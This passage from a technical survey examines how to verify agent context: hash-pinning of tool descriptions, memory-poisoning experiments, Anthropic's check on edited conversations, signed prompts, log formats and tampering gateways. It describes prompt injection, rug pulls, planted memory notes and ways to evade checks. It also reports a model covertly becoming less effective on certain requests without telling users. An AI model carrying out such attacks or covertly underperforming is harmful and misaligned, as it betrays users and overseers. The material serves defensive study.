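Li and colleagues used a separate template for each combination of attack and storage, so the wording of the attacks may explain part of the difference between the columns. They also excluded tasks that could not be completed even when a user asked for the malicious action directly. GPT-5.4 did not follow the average pattern. It never carried out a planted instruction left in the conversation, but did so in 35 percent of cases when the instruction was in memory or a skill.

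Planted text can also cause harm in a later session after a first attempt fails. Once Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a malicious instruction to memory, the attack succeeded in 41.0 percent of cases at the first opportunity, and in a cumulative 85.6 percent after a second opportunity in a new session. Li and colleagues then tried the attacks in OpenCode with working tools. About 40 percent succeeded against each of the two models they tested, so the problem is not limited to simulated tools.

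### Approving a text and pinning its hash

If someone has already reviewed an instruction file or tool description, software can detect later changes with a hash. Invariant Labs recommends this for tool descriptions, and developers call it pinning. For a text *t*, it works as follows:

1. A person reads *t* and approves it. The software stores the hash H(*t*) and a copy of the text.
2. Each time the agent is about to load the text, the software hashes the current version, *t*′.
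3. If H(*t*′) = H(*t*), the agent loads it. Otherwise the software keeps it out of the context, shows the person what changed and asks for approval again.

Unlike the travel company's commitment, this check needs no random number if the person approving the text can already read it. The software can use the stored copy to show what changed, which it could not work out from the hashes alone.

The hash has to cover everything the model reads. In Microsoft's example, a hash of only the tool's name and the summary shown to people would have stayed the same while the full description changed. The software also needs a list of approved files, because an AGENTS.md file that appears for the first time has no earlier hash to compare against. A check made only when the developer opened the project could have missed the file in NVIDIA's example, because the malicious library added it during the build.

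A program that can change the file may also be able to change the stored hash. NVIDIA's library ran code in the same environment as the agent, so a hash stored there would offer little protection. NVIDIA recommends limiting which files agents can write to and using centrally managed security software to protect important configuration files. The same software could store the hashes where the project's libraries can't access them.

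An unchanged tool description does not show how the tool behaves. The owner of an MCP server could leave the description alone and put malicious instructions in the tool's results.

### A malicious edit

Pinning would have caught the rug pull in Invariant's demonstration. The user approved a one-line description of a random-fact tool. On the second start, the hash would not have matched, and the software would have displayed a long new passage about sending WhatsApp messages. Even a user with no technical training might have wondered why a random-fact tool needed instructions about WhatsApp. Pinning would also have triggered an alert for NVIDIA's altered AGENTS.md, if the library could not access the stored hash.

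For Haiou, the result would depend more on the user. The software would have reported a change to Codex's global instructions, but a person who had just installed a bundle to change those instructions would expect an alert. They would have to read the new text to find the advertisement. If they approved it without reading, later checks would accept the advertisement and report its removal as a change, because they would compare the file with the approved version.

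The same problem arises when someone copies a configuration with a malicious rule from a forum and approves it. In the University of Washington tests, Haiku 4.5 deleted the credit card rule in four of ten sequences. If a user had approved the file with that rule in it, pinning would not have flagged the rule, but it would have flagged the deletion.

### An honest update

Most changes to instruction files and tool descriptions have ordinary reasons, such as a developer adding a test command or a tool maker correcting a typo. The software has to ask for approval again after these changes too, even though nothing is wrong.

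These false alarms can be frequent. Suppose an agent has 100 tools and each tool's description changes four times a year. The user would get 400 approval requests a year, more than one a day. If one change in a thousand is malicious, the user would approve harmless changes for about two and a half years, on average, before seeing a malicious one. By then, many people would be approving changes without reading them.

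Showing only the changed lines makes each review quicker. Software could also group several updates from one maker, or keep using the approved version until someone reviews the new one. A signature from a known author could further reduce the number of alerts, although it would not help if the author were the attacker. In Invariant's demonstration, the server's owner wrote both descriptions and could have signed both.

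Files that agents update themselves would cause still more alerts. In the University of Washington study, the workspace's instructions encouraged the agent to record useful information without asking first, on the grounds that an unnecessary note does little harm. Pinning every file would bring back the interruptions those instructions were meant to avoid. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review for the most influential files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Under that rule, a person would have seen GPT-5.2's attempt to move the instruction about the flawed package.

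### A memory the agent wrote itself

Suppose an agent reads a malicious page and saves a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent created the note, so there is no earlier approved version to compare it with. The software could hash the note when the agent saves it, but later checks would show only that nobody had edited the note since then. They would pass even though the account number was false from the start.

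A person or another model therefore has to judge the note before the agent saves it. A person may find it tedious to approve every note if the agent takes many, and may not know the supplier's real account number. Li and colleagues tested a monitor model that examined incoming content and blocked saves it considered unsafe. Across four models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 31.8 to 16.4 percent, the best result of the three defenses they tried.

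Gadgil and colleagues suggest separating memory into levels of trust, so that less trusted notes could supply facts but not override safety rules. This would help against a planted rule, such as the one about the credit card, but the agent could still use the false bank account, because that is a planted fact. Attacks using false information also had the highest average success rate in the tests by Li and colleagues.

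The software could instead save each note with the address of the page it came from and a hash of the page's text. The address would show that the account number came from a web page and not from the user, so the agent could check the number with the supplier before paying. If the operator later learned that the page was malicious, they could find and delete every note that came from it.

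## Anthropic's check that a conversation has not been edited

An agent's conversation history can also change between calls to the model. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic began checking for such changes in requests to Claude Fable 5.1, and it has since extended the check to newer models. Whenever a developer sends back a piece of Claude's earlier reasoning, the API tests whether the system prompt, tool descriptions or messages before it have changed. If they have, the API rejects the request or withholds the reasoning from Claude. Anthropic calls this preserved thinking.

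### Why the customer keeps the conversation

By default, Anthropic's API does not keep a conversation between calls, so the developer sends the full history with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. The travel company's server therefore stores the conversation and could alter any part of it before the next call. Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets developers write earlier "assistant" messages themselves. Since November 2, developers can let the API keep the conversation in a beta feature called message threads, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

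The API treats Claude's reasoning more strictly. Claude may reason through a problem before answering, and the API returns this reasoning in a "thinking block." Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, in a field called the signature. The developer can read at most a summary written by another model. When the developer sends the block back, the API decrypts the reasoning and restores it to Claude's context, so Claude can continue from where it stopped.

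The field's name is slightly misleading because developers cannot check this signature as they could an ordinary digital signature. The API already used the signature to verify that Claude had produced the reasoning, and the new check also verifies what came before that reasoning.

### Three turns of a conversation

Suppose the traveler asks for a refundable flight to Lisbon, then asks whether the evening flight is direct, and finally tells the agent to book it. Let *S* be the system prompt and tool descriptions. The traveler's messages are *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, Claude's thinking blocks are *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, and its answers are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. Leaving out the tool calls, the exchange looks like this:

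| Turn | The company sends | The API returns | Text to which the new block is tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *S*, *u*₁ | *t*₁, *a*₁ | *S*, *u*₁ |
| 2 | *S*, *u*₁, *t*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂ | *t*₂, *a*₂ | *S*, *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂ |
| 3 | *S*, *u*₁, *t*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *t*₂, *a*₂, *u*₃ | *t*₃, *a*₃ | *S*, *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, *u*₃ |

If the company's software changes a price in *a*₁ before the third turn, *t*₁ still passes because it comes before the changed text, but *t*₂ fails. If the software changes the system prompt, both blocks fail.

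On accounts where Anthropic enforces the check, the API by default rejects the whole request when a block fails. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* says the error message can name what changed, such as the tools list or the first message that differs. Resending the request does not help, and neither does fixing the code if the stored conversation still contains the edit. The developer can instead tell the API to drop the failing blocks. Claude then answers the edited conversation without the reasoning in those blocks, and the response lists the dropped blocks.

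Anthropic describes these rules but not the cryptography behind them. One simple design would use a hash. After the second turn, the API would compute

*h* = H(*S* ‖ *u*₁ ‖ *a*₁ ‖ *u*₂)

and encrypt *h* together with the reasoning in *t*₂. On the third turn, it would decrypt the block, hash the text that now comes before it and compare the result with *h*. The real check must do more than this, because it also covers the order of the thinking blocks. Developers may remove the oldest ones, but if they remove one from the middle, every later block fails.

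According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, reordering messages counts as a change, but adjusting how much effort Claude should put into its answers does not. If a message links to an image, the check covers the image's contents, not its address, so a new link to the same file passes and a different image at the old link fails.

### Models and accounts

Anthropic started with new customers. The table combines the release dates in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) with the rules in a help-center article, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*:

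| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts on which Anthropic enforces the check | Is reasoning limited to one account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | Yes |
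| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | All | Yes |

On older accounts, the first four models still receive reasoning that fails the check unless the developer has chosen enforcement. Claude Mythos 5.1 did not run the check at its September release, but Anthropic's current documentation lists it among the models that do. The rules also apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

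The account limit, introduced with Sonnet 5.5, allows only the account that produced a thinking block, or a linked account, to use the block. Accounts within the same parent organization are linked automatically. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it and continues the request without an error. Anthropic gives two reasons for the limit. Because the reasoning is encrypted, people can share a transcript without noticing that the reasoning contains private information. The limit also makes it harder for a banned customer to move collected transcripts to a new account.

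Blocks are also tied to models. For instance, Opus 5.5 cannot use reasoning from Fable 5.1. If a developer switches from Fable to Opus and back, the API leaves out Fable's reasoning while Opus answers and restores it afterward.

### The stated purpose

Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Its terms prohibit customers from doing this without authorization. It says that altering earlier turns is a common technique in campaigns to extract Claude's reasoning, and that a rival model trained on the results could gain abilities such as hacking without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes large networks of fraudulent accounts, run by services that resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because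 it saw the most abuse there.

The explanation fits the design, because the check protects reasoning and acts only when someone sends reasoning back. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its models. The help-center article gives no figures on how much distillation the check has prevented.

Other providers also return encrypted reasoning but document different rules. OpenAI offers it to developers who do not want OpenAI to store their conversations. When OpenAI does store them, a developer can continue from an earlier response without carrying over its system instructions. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* says this makes it "simple to swap out" those instructions. Anthropic's check would treat the same swap as an edit.

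Google tells developers to return its "thought signatures" exactly as received. Google's *Thought signatures* says Gemini 3 models reject a request if a signature is missing during tool use. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives better performance as the reason and does not mention distillation there. Google's stated rule covers the signature itself, while Anthropic's also covers the text around it.

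### Costs for honest developers

Developers have ordinary reasons to edit a conversation. Many shorten long ones by replacing old turns with a summary and keeping the most recent turns word for word. The kept turns contain thinking blocks that Claude produced after reading the full history, so those blocks now fail the check. Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason developers need to change their software. Some agents cause the same error by inserting a reminder into an earlier message and deleting it before the next request, and others by adding or removing tools as the task changes.

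Anthropic offers alternatives to editing the conversation. Its API can now summarize old turns itself, while keeping recent turns and their reasoning valid. For new instructions, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* recommends adding a system message when it becomes relevant instead of editing the original system prompt. Developers can also mark such a message to apply for only one turn. It then stays in the history they send, but Claude no longer sees it after the next user message. A separate beta feature lets developers change the tools without altering earlier turns. Unlike a summary, added messages and tool changes leave the beginning of the conversation unchanged, so the API can reuse work from earlier calls and charge less for it.

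A developer who can't switch immediately can have the API drop the failing blocks, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can make Claude generate more text. Losing reasoning can also affect how an agent behaves. An earlier bug in Claude Code repeatedly dropped thinking blocks, and Anthropic found that this made Claude increasingly forget why it had chosen its course of action. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made them use up their allowances faster.

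OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, calls the feature "prefix-locked thinking." It warns customers that enforcement depends on which provider serves the request, and that providers that now accept edited histories could start rejecting them. It passes Anthropic's error on to the customer and drops reasoning only if the customer asks. In its guide, OpenRouter presents this as a technical change to prepare for and does not object to it.

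Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* explains that if a developer deletes a malicious web page from an agent's conversation history, the developer must also delete all of Claude's later reasoning. This is inconvenient but useful, because that reasoning may repeat or rely on the attacker's instructions, and the developer cannot read it to check. Claude's visible answers can have the same problem, but the API does not require the developer to remove them.

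A fault at Anthropic can also cause the API to reject a conversation that has not been edited. On January 23, 2026, months before the new check, the API rejected valid thinking blocks when customers moved conversations between Anthropic's own service and those of Amazon and Google. In *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic advised customers not to mix the platforms until it had fixed the problem. Developers cannot test a signature themselves, so they had to rely on Anthropic to tell them that the fault was not in their own software.

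### Whom the check protects

If an intruder edits one of the travel company's stored conversations, the next request may fail and alert the company. But the check runs only on thinking blocks that the developer sends back, so an intruder who deletes all the thinking blocks after the edit can avoid the error, and Claude will answer the altered history.

The check prevents people from combining Claude's old reasoning with a different history, but it does not protect the traveler from the company. The company can add a line in which the traveler accepts a nonrefundable fare and let the API drop the reasoning that follows. The request then goes through with the false line in it. Any error or list of dropped blocks goes to the company, which already knows about the edit.

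A conversation that was false from its first turn passes the check without any such workaround. If a gateway changes "refundable" to "cheapest" in the traveler's first message and makes the same change in every later request, Anthropic always receives the same text, so the check passes even though the traveler never wrote that message. The check also passes if the agent reads a page containing a prompt injection and the developer sends that page back unchanged on every turn.

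The same limit applies to altered tool descriptions. When Anthropic's API fetches the descriptions from an MCP server and the developer has not fixed the list, Fable 5.2 treats a change between requests as an edit. It could catch a "rug pull" like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated, but only if the description changed during a conversation. A conversation that began after the change would have no earlier version to compare with the malicious one. Pinning the approved description can cover both cases.

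Anthropic uses these checks to verify the conversation that the customer sends. The customer cannot use a thinking block to check whether Anthropic placed one of its reminders after the user's message, or whether the model read anything else that the customer did not send. The customer can compare its own copy of the history with what it sent, and an agent's software can keep a hash chain for that purpose, but neither shows what Anthropic gave the model. The error messages and lists of dropped blocks also come from Anthropic, so they do not give the customer an independent check.

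In June 2026, customers also had reason to want a check on Anthropic. The public learned from an Anthropic system card that Claude would identify requests related to developing frontier language models and become less effective at them without notifying the user (Willison, 2026). After an outcry, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make every such intervention visible.

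A signed hash of the complete context would at least commit Anthropic to one account of what Claude received. It would not reveal a restriction that Anthropic imposed without adding text, such as sending the request to a weaker model.

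## Signed prompts and hash-chained context

Anthropic's check runs on Anthropic's servers and protects Claude's reasoning. A company that runs several agents needs a different check, one that lets an agent verify who wrote an instruction it receives from another agent and what the sender had permission to ask for. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes signing every instruction and linking the records of an agent's work in a hash chain. The design extends a security platform from MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works.

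In systems that use signed prompts and hash-chained context, the language model proposes an action, and ordinary software in front of each tool, called a policy enforcement point, decides whether to carry it out. These checks aren't meant to make the model itself trustworthy. CaMeL also puts its checks outside the model, but relies on a trusted interpreter to run the whole plan. Signatures let agents and tools that run as separate programs check one another's messages.

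### Authenticated prompts

An authenticated prompt is a record with five main parts:

*P* = (text, id, parent, policy, *σ*)

The text is the instruction, the parent is the prompt that led to it, and the policy lists what the agent may do while carrying it out. The last part, *σ*, is a signature. The agent that writes the prompt hashes the other parts together with some metadata, then signs the hash with its private key:

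*σ* = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), *K*)

A registry holds every agent's public key, so any enforcement point can check the signature.

The first prompt in a task is the root. Every later prompt includes the text, identifier and signature of its parent and of the root. This keeps each record small however long the chain becomes, but a verifier checking every step has to get the prompts in between from somewhere else. As an optional check, a language model can compare the latest instruction with the root's text and score how far it has drifted from the original request.

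A policy contains a set of allowed resources *A*, a set of denied resources *D*, and constraints such as "read only." When an agent derives a new prompt, the software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organization:

*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organization)

*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organization)

An agent can therefore use a resource only if all three policies allow it and none denies it. Where constraints differ, the strictest applies.

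### Authenticated context

Rajagopalan and Rao use "context" for the state that an agent's software keeps, such as the conversation history, intermediate results and approvals. They distinguish it from the model's context window, so a valid record of this state does not show what text the model received.

Each context belongs to one user or agent, and nobody else may update it. The software starts with *H*₀, a hash of the initial state, and computes a new hash after every operation:

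*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ *σ* ‖ result)

Here *σ* is the signature on the request for the operation. Because each hash depends on the previous one, altering an early record changes every hash after it. The software also numbers the states and includes the current number in each request, so an enforcement point can reject an old request if someone resends it. Each completed step leaves a signed record that later steps can require. For example, a company could block the use of customer data until such a record shows that an earlier step anonymized it.

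### A forged booking instruction

Suppose the travel company uses one agent to plan trips and another to search for fares. The traveler asks for a refundable flight to Lisbon on Friday. The planning agent signs the root prompt, *P*₀, and then a prompt for the search agent, *P*₁:

| Prompt | Text | Allowed | Denied | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₀ | Book a refundable flight to Lisbon on Friday | Search fares, read airline pages, book flights | Passport files | 400 euros |
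| *P*₁ | Find Friday's refundable fares | Search fares, read airline pages | Passport files | 400 euros |

Booking is missing from *P*₁ because the search agent's own policy does not include it.

An intruder who can write to the message queue between the agents inserts a prompt to book a nonrefundable flight and names the planning agent as its author. The enforcement point at the search agent looks up the planning agent's public key, finds that the signature does not match it, and rejects the prompt.

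The intruder could try the stored history instead. Suppose it records a fare search, which gave *H*₁, and then the reading of a refund page, which gave *H*₂. The intruder inserts a line *f* between them, in which the traveler accepts a nonrefundable fare. The software recomputes the second hash as

*H*₂′ = SHA256(*H*₁ ‖ *f* ‖ *σ*₂ ‖ result₂)

This differs from the recorded *H*₂, so the check fails at the first record after the forgery. An intruder with full control of the storage could also replace *H*₂ and all later hashes, since anyone can compute SHA-256. But every operation in the history needs a request signed with a key the intruder doesn't have.

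If an instruction planted in an airline's page leads the search agent to ask for passport files, the agent writes and signs that request itself. The signature is valid, but the enforcement point at the passport store blocks the request because *P*₁ inherited the denial.

Like Anthropic's check, these checks cannot detect changes made to the traveler's message before it reaches the planning agent, because that agent, not the traveler, signs *P*₀.

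### Four theorems and 24 attacks

In the threat model, attackers control outside documents and databases, can influence the conversation, and know the tools and policies. They cannot break the cryptography, corrupt the registry of public keys or alter the model's output. The last assumption excludes a gateway that rewrites the model's answers. Protecting against such a gateway would require a receipt signed by the provider.

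The paper states four theorems: permissions never grow from one prompt to the next, a denied resource stays denied, a chain of prompts has a maximum length, and no later prompt can reach a resource the root denied. All four follow from the definitions. For instance, intersecting one set with another cannot add members, and the maximum length holds because the software rejects any prompt beyond it. These guarantees do not depend on how the model behaves, but they apply only to the resources a policy covers. If a passport number also appears in an email the agent may read, denying access to the passport files does not protect the number.

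The guarantees also require software that applies the rules. In the published pseudocode, the enforcement point verifies the caller's signature and combines the request's policy with those of the tool and the organization. It does not compare the request's policy with the parent's, although the paper describes checks on the parent elsewhere. Without that comparison, an attacker-controlled agent could sign a request with a wider policy than it inherited.

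Rajagopalan and Rao used 24 attacks in their tests, in six categories: injection, obfuscation, gradual drift in meaning, altered context, chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and replay. They report 100 percent detection, no false alarms and an overhead of 1.8 percent, but they don't state how many harmless requests they tested. They leave the full details of the evaluation for a later version.

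The perfect score combines results from different kinds of tests. Replayed or altered records fail because of how signatures and sequence numbers work, so those tests mainly check for programming errors. Stopping the five attacks that reword a forbidden request depends on a language model recognizing the meaning, a check the paper classes as advisory. For one of the five, the paper credits a vote among three models, which it lists elsewhere as future work.

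A companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), reports the same perfect result on 174 test cases. It also reports that signing a request takes about 0.10 milliseconds, verifying it 0.09 and updating the hash chain less than 0.02, while a check by a language model takes 150 to 500 milliseconds. The model check therefore takes roughly 700 to 2,400 times as long as the three cryptographic steps together.

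### Correctly signed mistakes

A bad instruction can carry a valid signature. Rajagopalan and Rao concede that their system cannot tell whether a policy is complete or correct. The system also does not verify intent or prevent an agent from misusing its legitimate permissions.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured how much this matters in a separate system where agents exchange signed messages (*Signed but Not Safe*, 2026). They used invented business tasks, such as approving a payment, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. One agent reads the user's request and lists its mandatory requirements, each with a quotation and a condition that software can check. Software signs the list. Two other agents propose settings, a fourth combines them into a decision, and software compares that decision with the list.

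The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that violated one of the user's original requirements:

| Model | Unsigned list, altered in transit | Signed list, altered in transit | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, one line injected before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

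By design, signing stopped every change made in transit, and the system then refused to act. Signing could not protect against an attacker who added a line to the text that the first agent read. Every violation in the last column came from a requirements list that was already wrong when the software signed it. These are small models, and stronger ones may extract requirements more reliably. But in a 12-task test of GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, the same attack raised the violation rate from 8.3 to 75.0 percent.

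Chen and colleagues also designed checks to run before signing, such as a search for sentences that contain words like "must" but are missing from the list. On the recorded runs, these checks blocked every violation caused by the injected line. They also blocked 45.8 percent of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1 percent with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2 percent with gemma-4-12b. Some of the checks' word lists came from the attack templates, so attacks with new wording might get through.

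Permissions can cause a similar problem. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), software outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, as designed. But in 31 of 42 other trials, an intermediary with valid permission to delete certain files got the agent to delete files covered by that permission.

### Stolen keys

Someone who steals an agent's private key can sign anything in that agent's name. Rajagopalan and Rao's *Authenticated Workflows* limits the damage by giving each session new keys that expire automatically, letting administrators revoke a key immediately, and restricting a compromised component to what its policy permits. The registry of public keys remains a weak point. The design assumes that nobody can replace the keys in it, but anyone who did could pose as any agent.

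*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes keeping the signing key in a device that signs on the agent's behalf without releasing the key. This makes the key harder to steal, but an agent hijacked by a prompt injection can still ask the device for a signature. The paper therefore treats preventing unauthorized signatures as a separate question.

Few agents had signing keys that an attacker could steal in 2025. *HDP* (2026), which describes a protocol for signing the chain of delegation from a person to an agent, cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

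### Pages that nobody signed

*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) proposes checking signatures on outside text against a list of trusted public keys before the text enters the context. This could work for a company's own manuals or a supplier's price list, but not for ordinary browsing, because most web pages, including the airline's refund page, are unsigned.

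An operator can instead let the page in and sign a label that marks it as untrusted. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, tested such labels on models from two providers. Current models are not trained to recognize the labels, so Peh explained them in the prompt. Attacks succeeded in 260 of 300 tests without the labels and in none with them. The attacks were direct commands and forged labels. Peh did not test instructions in retrieved documents.

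Signing a label prevents an attacker from forging a "trusted" one, but it cannot make the model act on the label. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label inside the model.

Rajagopalan and Rao rely on tool policies rather than on the model resisting injected instructions. In one of their examples, an instruction planted in a financial document leads the model to request a file of login credentials. The request has a valid signature, but the file tool's policy denies access to such files. This works if the attacker wants something the policy forbids. But if a page falsely claims that the cheaper refundable fares have sold out, the travel company's agents may book a 390-euro ticket when a 250-euro one is available, and every check will pass.

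### AIVS: a format for session logs

Outsiders can make more use of an operator's records if they can check them without the operator's software. *AIVS* (Agentic Integrity Verification Standard; Stone, 2026) proposes a file format for this purpose. Each file contains a log of an agent's actions, a summary, a signature, the signer's public key and a short Python program that checks the log offline.

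Each row of the log contains a hash of its row number, session, action type, tool, cost and time, and of the previous row's hash. Stone left the action's inputs and outputs out of the hash so that software could shorten them without breaking the chain. As a result, someone could change the log's record of which web page the agent opened, or of what the page contained, and both the hash chain and the signature would remain valid. Stone writes that a file proves exactly which JavaScript code an agent ran, but the code and its hash are both stored among the unprotected inputs.

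Adding a hash of the full inputs and outputs to each row would fix this and still allow shorter copies in the log. The format has an optional feature in which one file includes a hash of the whole previous file. Without it, an AIVS file commits to the sequence of actions but not to what the agent read.

The signature is also optional, and without one anybody can edit a row and recompute the later hashes. Even if the log is signed, a forger could alter it, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, so the recipient needs to get the right key from another source. Stone acknowledges this and warns that an agent that controls its own log can fabricate it from the start. The draft recommends a separate logging process or an outside service. A dishonest sender could also enclose a checking program that always prints "VERIFIED," so a careful recipient would use the separately distributed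 version.

AIVS is a draft, not a standard, despite its name. Stone submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts are valid for at most six months, and the current version, from September 4, 2026, expires on March 8, 2027. The IETF's record of the first version, from March, lists no responsible director and no intended status.

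Stone also co-chairs the *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, a discussion group at W3C, the main standards body for the web. The group calls the format a starting point. Its other chair, Erik Newton, wrote in May that the group had not ratified any format and that he was not aware of the IETF draft, according to a mailing-list message that quotes him (Di Maio, 2026).

### Harmless changes of format

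Programs often exchange records in JSON, a text format in which the order of the fields and the spaces between them don't affect a record's meaning but do affect its hash. Two programs can therefore hold the same record and compute different hashes. The usual solution is for both to convert the record to a canonical form before hashing, such as one with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them. AIVS and the system that Chen and colleagues tested both use a canonical form.

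The first version of AIVS joined the fields with colons, which allowed two different records to have the same hash. For example, the action "read:file" with the tool "browser" and the action "read" with the tool "file:browser" both give the text "read:file:browser". Stone switched to canonical JSON in April to remove this weakness. The signature formula in *Protecting Context and Prompts* also joins fields end to end, so an implementation has to mark where each field ends.

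A canonical form does not help when an intermediary rewrites the text. Chen and colleagues had a language model shorten the messages between agents, and with Qwen3-8B the receiving software rejected 2.1 percent of the signed lists. Peh treats any change to the signed format as evidence of tampering. This is cautious, but it stops the task even if the change was harmless.

Authenticated prompts offer another way to handle an honest edit. An agent that shortens an instruction can sign the short version as a new prompt, with the original as its parent. The recipient then has both texts and knows who made the change. Someone still has to compare them, because the signature would be valid even if the short version left out the word "refundable".

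## Signed receipts for requests that pass through intermediaries

Rajagopalan and Rao's signed prompts protect messages between a company's own agents, but they don't protect against a gateway that rewrites the model's answers. Gateways, which some researchers call routers or relays, often sell access to models at a discount or in countries where the provider does not operate. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a request may pass through several gateways in a row, and customers usually see only the first.

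### How often gateways alter traffic

Some gateways tamper with replies. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid gateways and 400 free ones. One paid and eight free gateways inserted malicious code into the model's tool calls, which an agent would normally carry out. In one case the changes began only after 50 requests, and in another they affected only sessions where the agent ran commands without asking the user, so a short test could have missed them. Seventeen gateways used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

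Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026) studied 20 gateways selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 in October 2026 and found no inserted code in 3,332 replies. They chose services with public prices, English websites and card or PayPal payment, whereas most of the gateways in the earlier study were free. They also sent only single, harmless requests, which would not have triggered a gateway that waits for an unsupervised session to insert code.

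*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more signs of swapped models. It identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers. It tested eight models at each of three services, using a program that identifies a model from its answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through each of the three services.

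When Zhang and colleagues tested the program on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. But a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. In two of the 11 cases, the answers matched a larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. A seller trying to save money would have no reason to make that substitution.

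*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways with a similar method. Its classifier identified GPT-5 as the source of 97 percent of the answers from OpenAI's own service. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, that share ranged from 13 to 97 percent and was below half at three of them.

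A gateway can also change the answers by changing the input. Lin and colleagues held 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o and asked near the end about a preference the user had stated earlier. The answer at turn 24 was correct in all five conversations through OpenAI, but in only one of five through one gateway. The gateway may have cut earlier messages to save money, or used a weaker model.

Wu and colleagues found that nine of the 20 gateways they tested differed in accuracy from the official service for at least one model. Seven of the nine were among the ten cheapest gateways, though this difference between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Five gateways also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, and two gateways reported 4,416. Either a long hidden system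 prompt or a false count would explain this. Wu and colleagues could check their account balance at one of the five gateways, which had charged them for the extra tokens.

None of these samples was random, so they do not give a rate for gateways in general. Outside tests can also miss a gateway that swaps models for only some requests. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, their test detected the swap only 4 percent of the time when a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers were replaced with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Liu and colleagues noted in April 2026 that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the customer and the model.

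### What AEX signs

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed receipt to each reply. AEX (Attestation Extension) leaves the rest of the request and reply in their usual format. The signer, called the issuer, can be the provider or a gateway that the customer trusts. Customers ask for a receipt in the request. If they mark it as required, a service that cannot supply one should return an error.

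Suppose the travel company sends a request *R* through a gateway and gets a reply *O*, with the provider as issuer. Leaving out some labels and formatting, the receipt contains two hashes:

*r* = H(*b* ‖ *R* ‖ *n*)

*o* = H(*O*)

Here *n* is a random number chosen by the company, and *b* is a rule that sets which parts of the request the hash covers. The provider signs *r* and *o* together, so nobody can attach the receipt to a different reply. The company recomputes both hashes from its own copies of the request and the reply, compares them with the receipt and checks the signature. The random number hides the request, as in the company's commitment to its system prompt, and also helps the company notice if someone resends an old receipt.

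The rule can cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. When it covers only certain fields, the hash also records which of them were absent. If the company lists the tools field but sends no tools, a gateway cannot add one unnoticed. If the rule covers only the messages, a gateway could change the requested model unnoticed.

### An honest gateway

Gateways sometimes have good reasons to change a request, such as converting it to a format the provider accepts. AEX lets each intermediary sign a record of its change. With two gateways, a request would travel as follows:

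1. The travel company computes *r* and sends its request to the first gateway.
2. The first gateway renames an outdated setting, computes the new hash *r*₁ and signs a record that *r* became *r*₁.
3. The second gateway adds a maximum length for the reply and signs a record that *r*₁ became *r*₂.
4. The provider runs the model on the changed request and signs a receipt containing *r*, *r*₂, *o* and both records.
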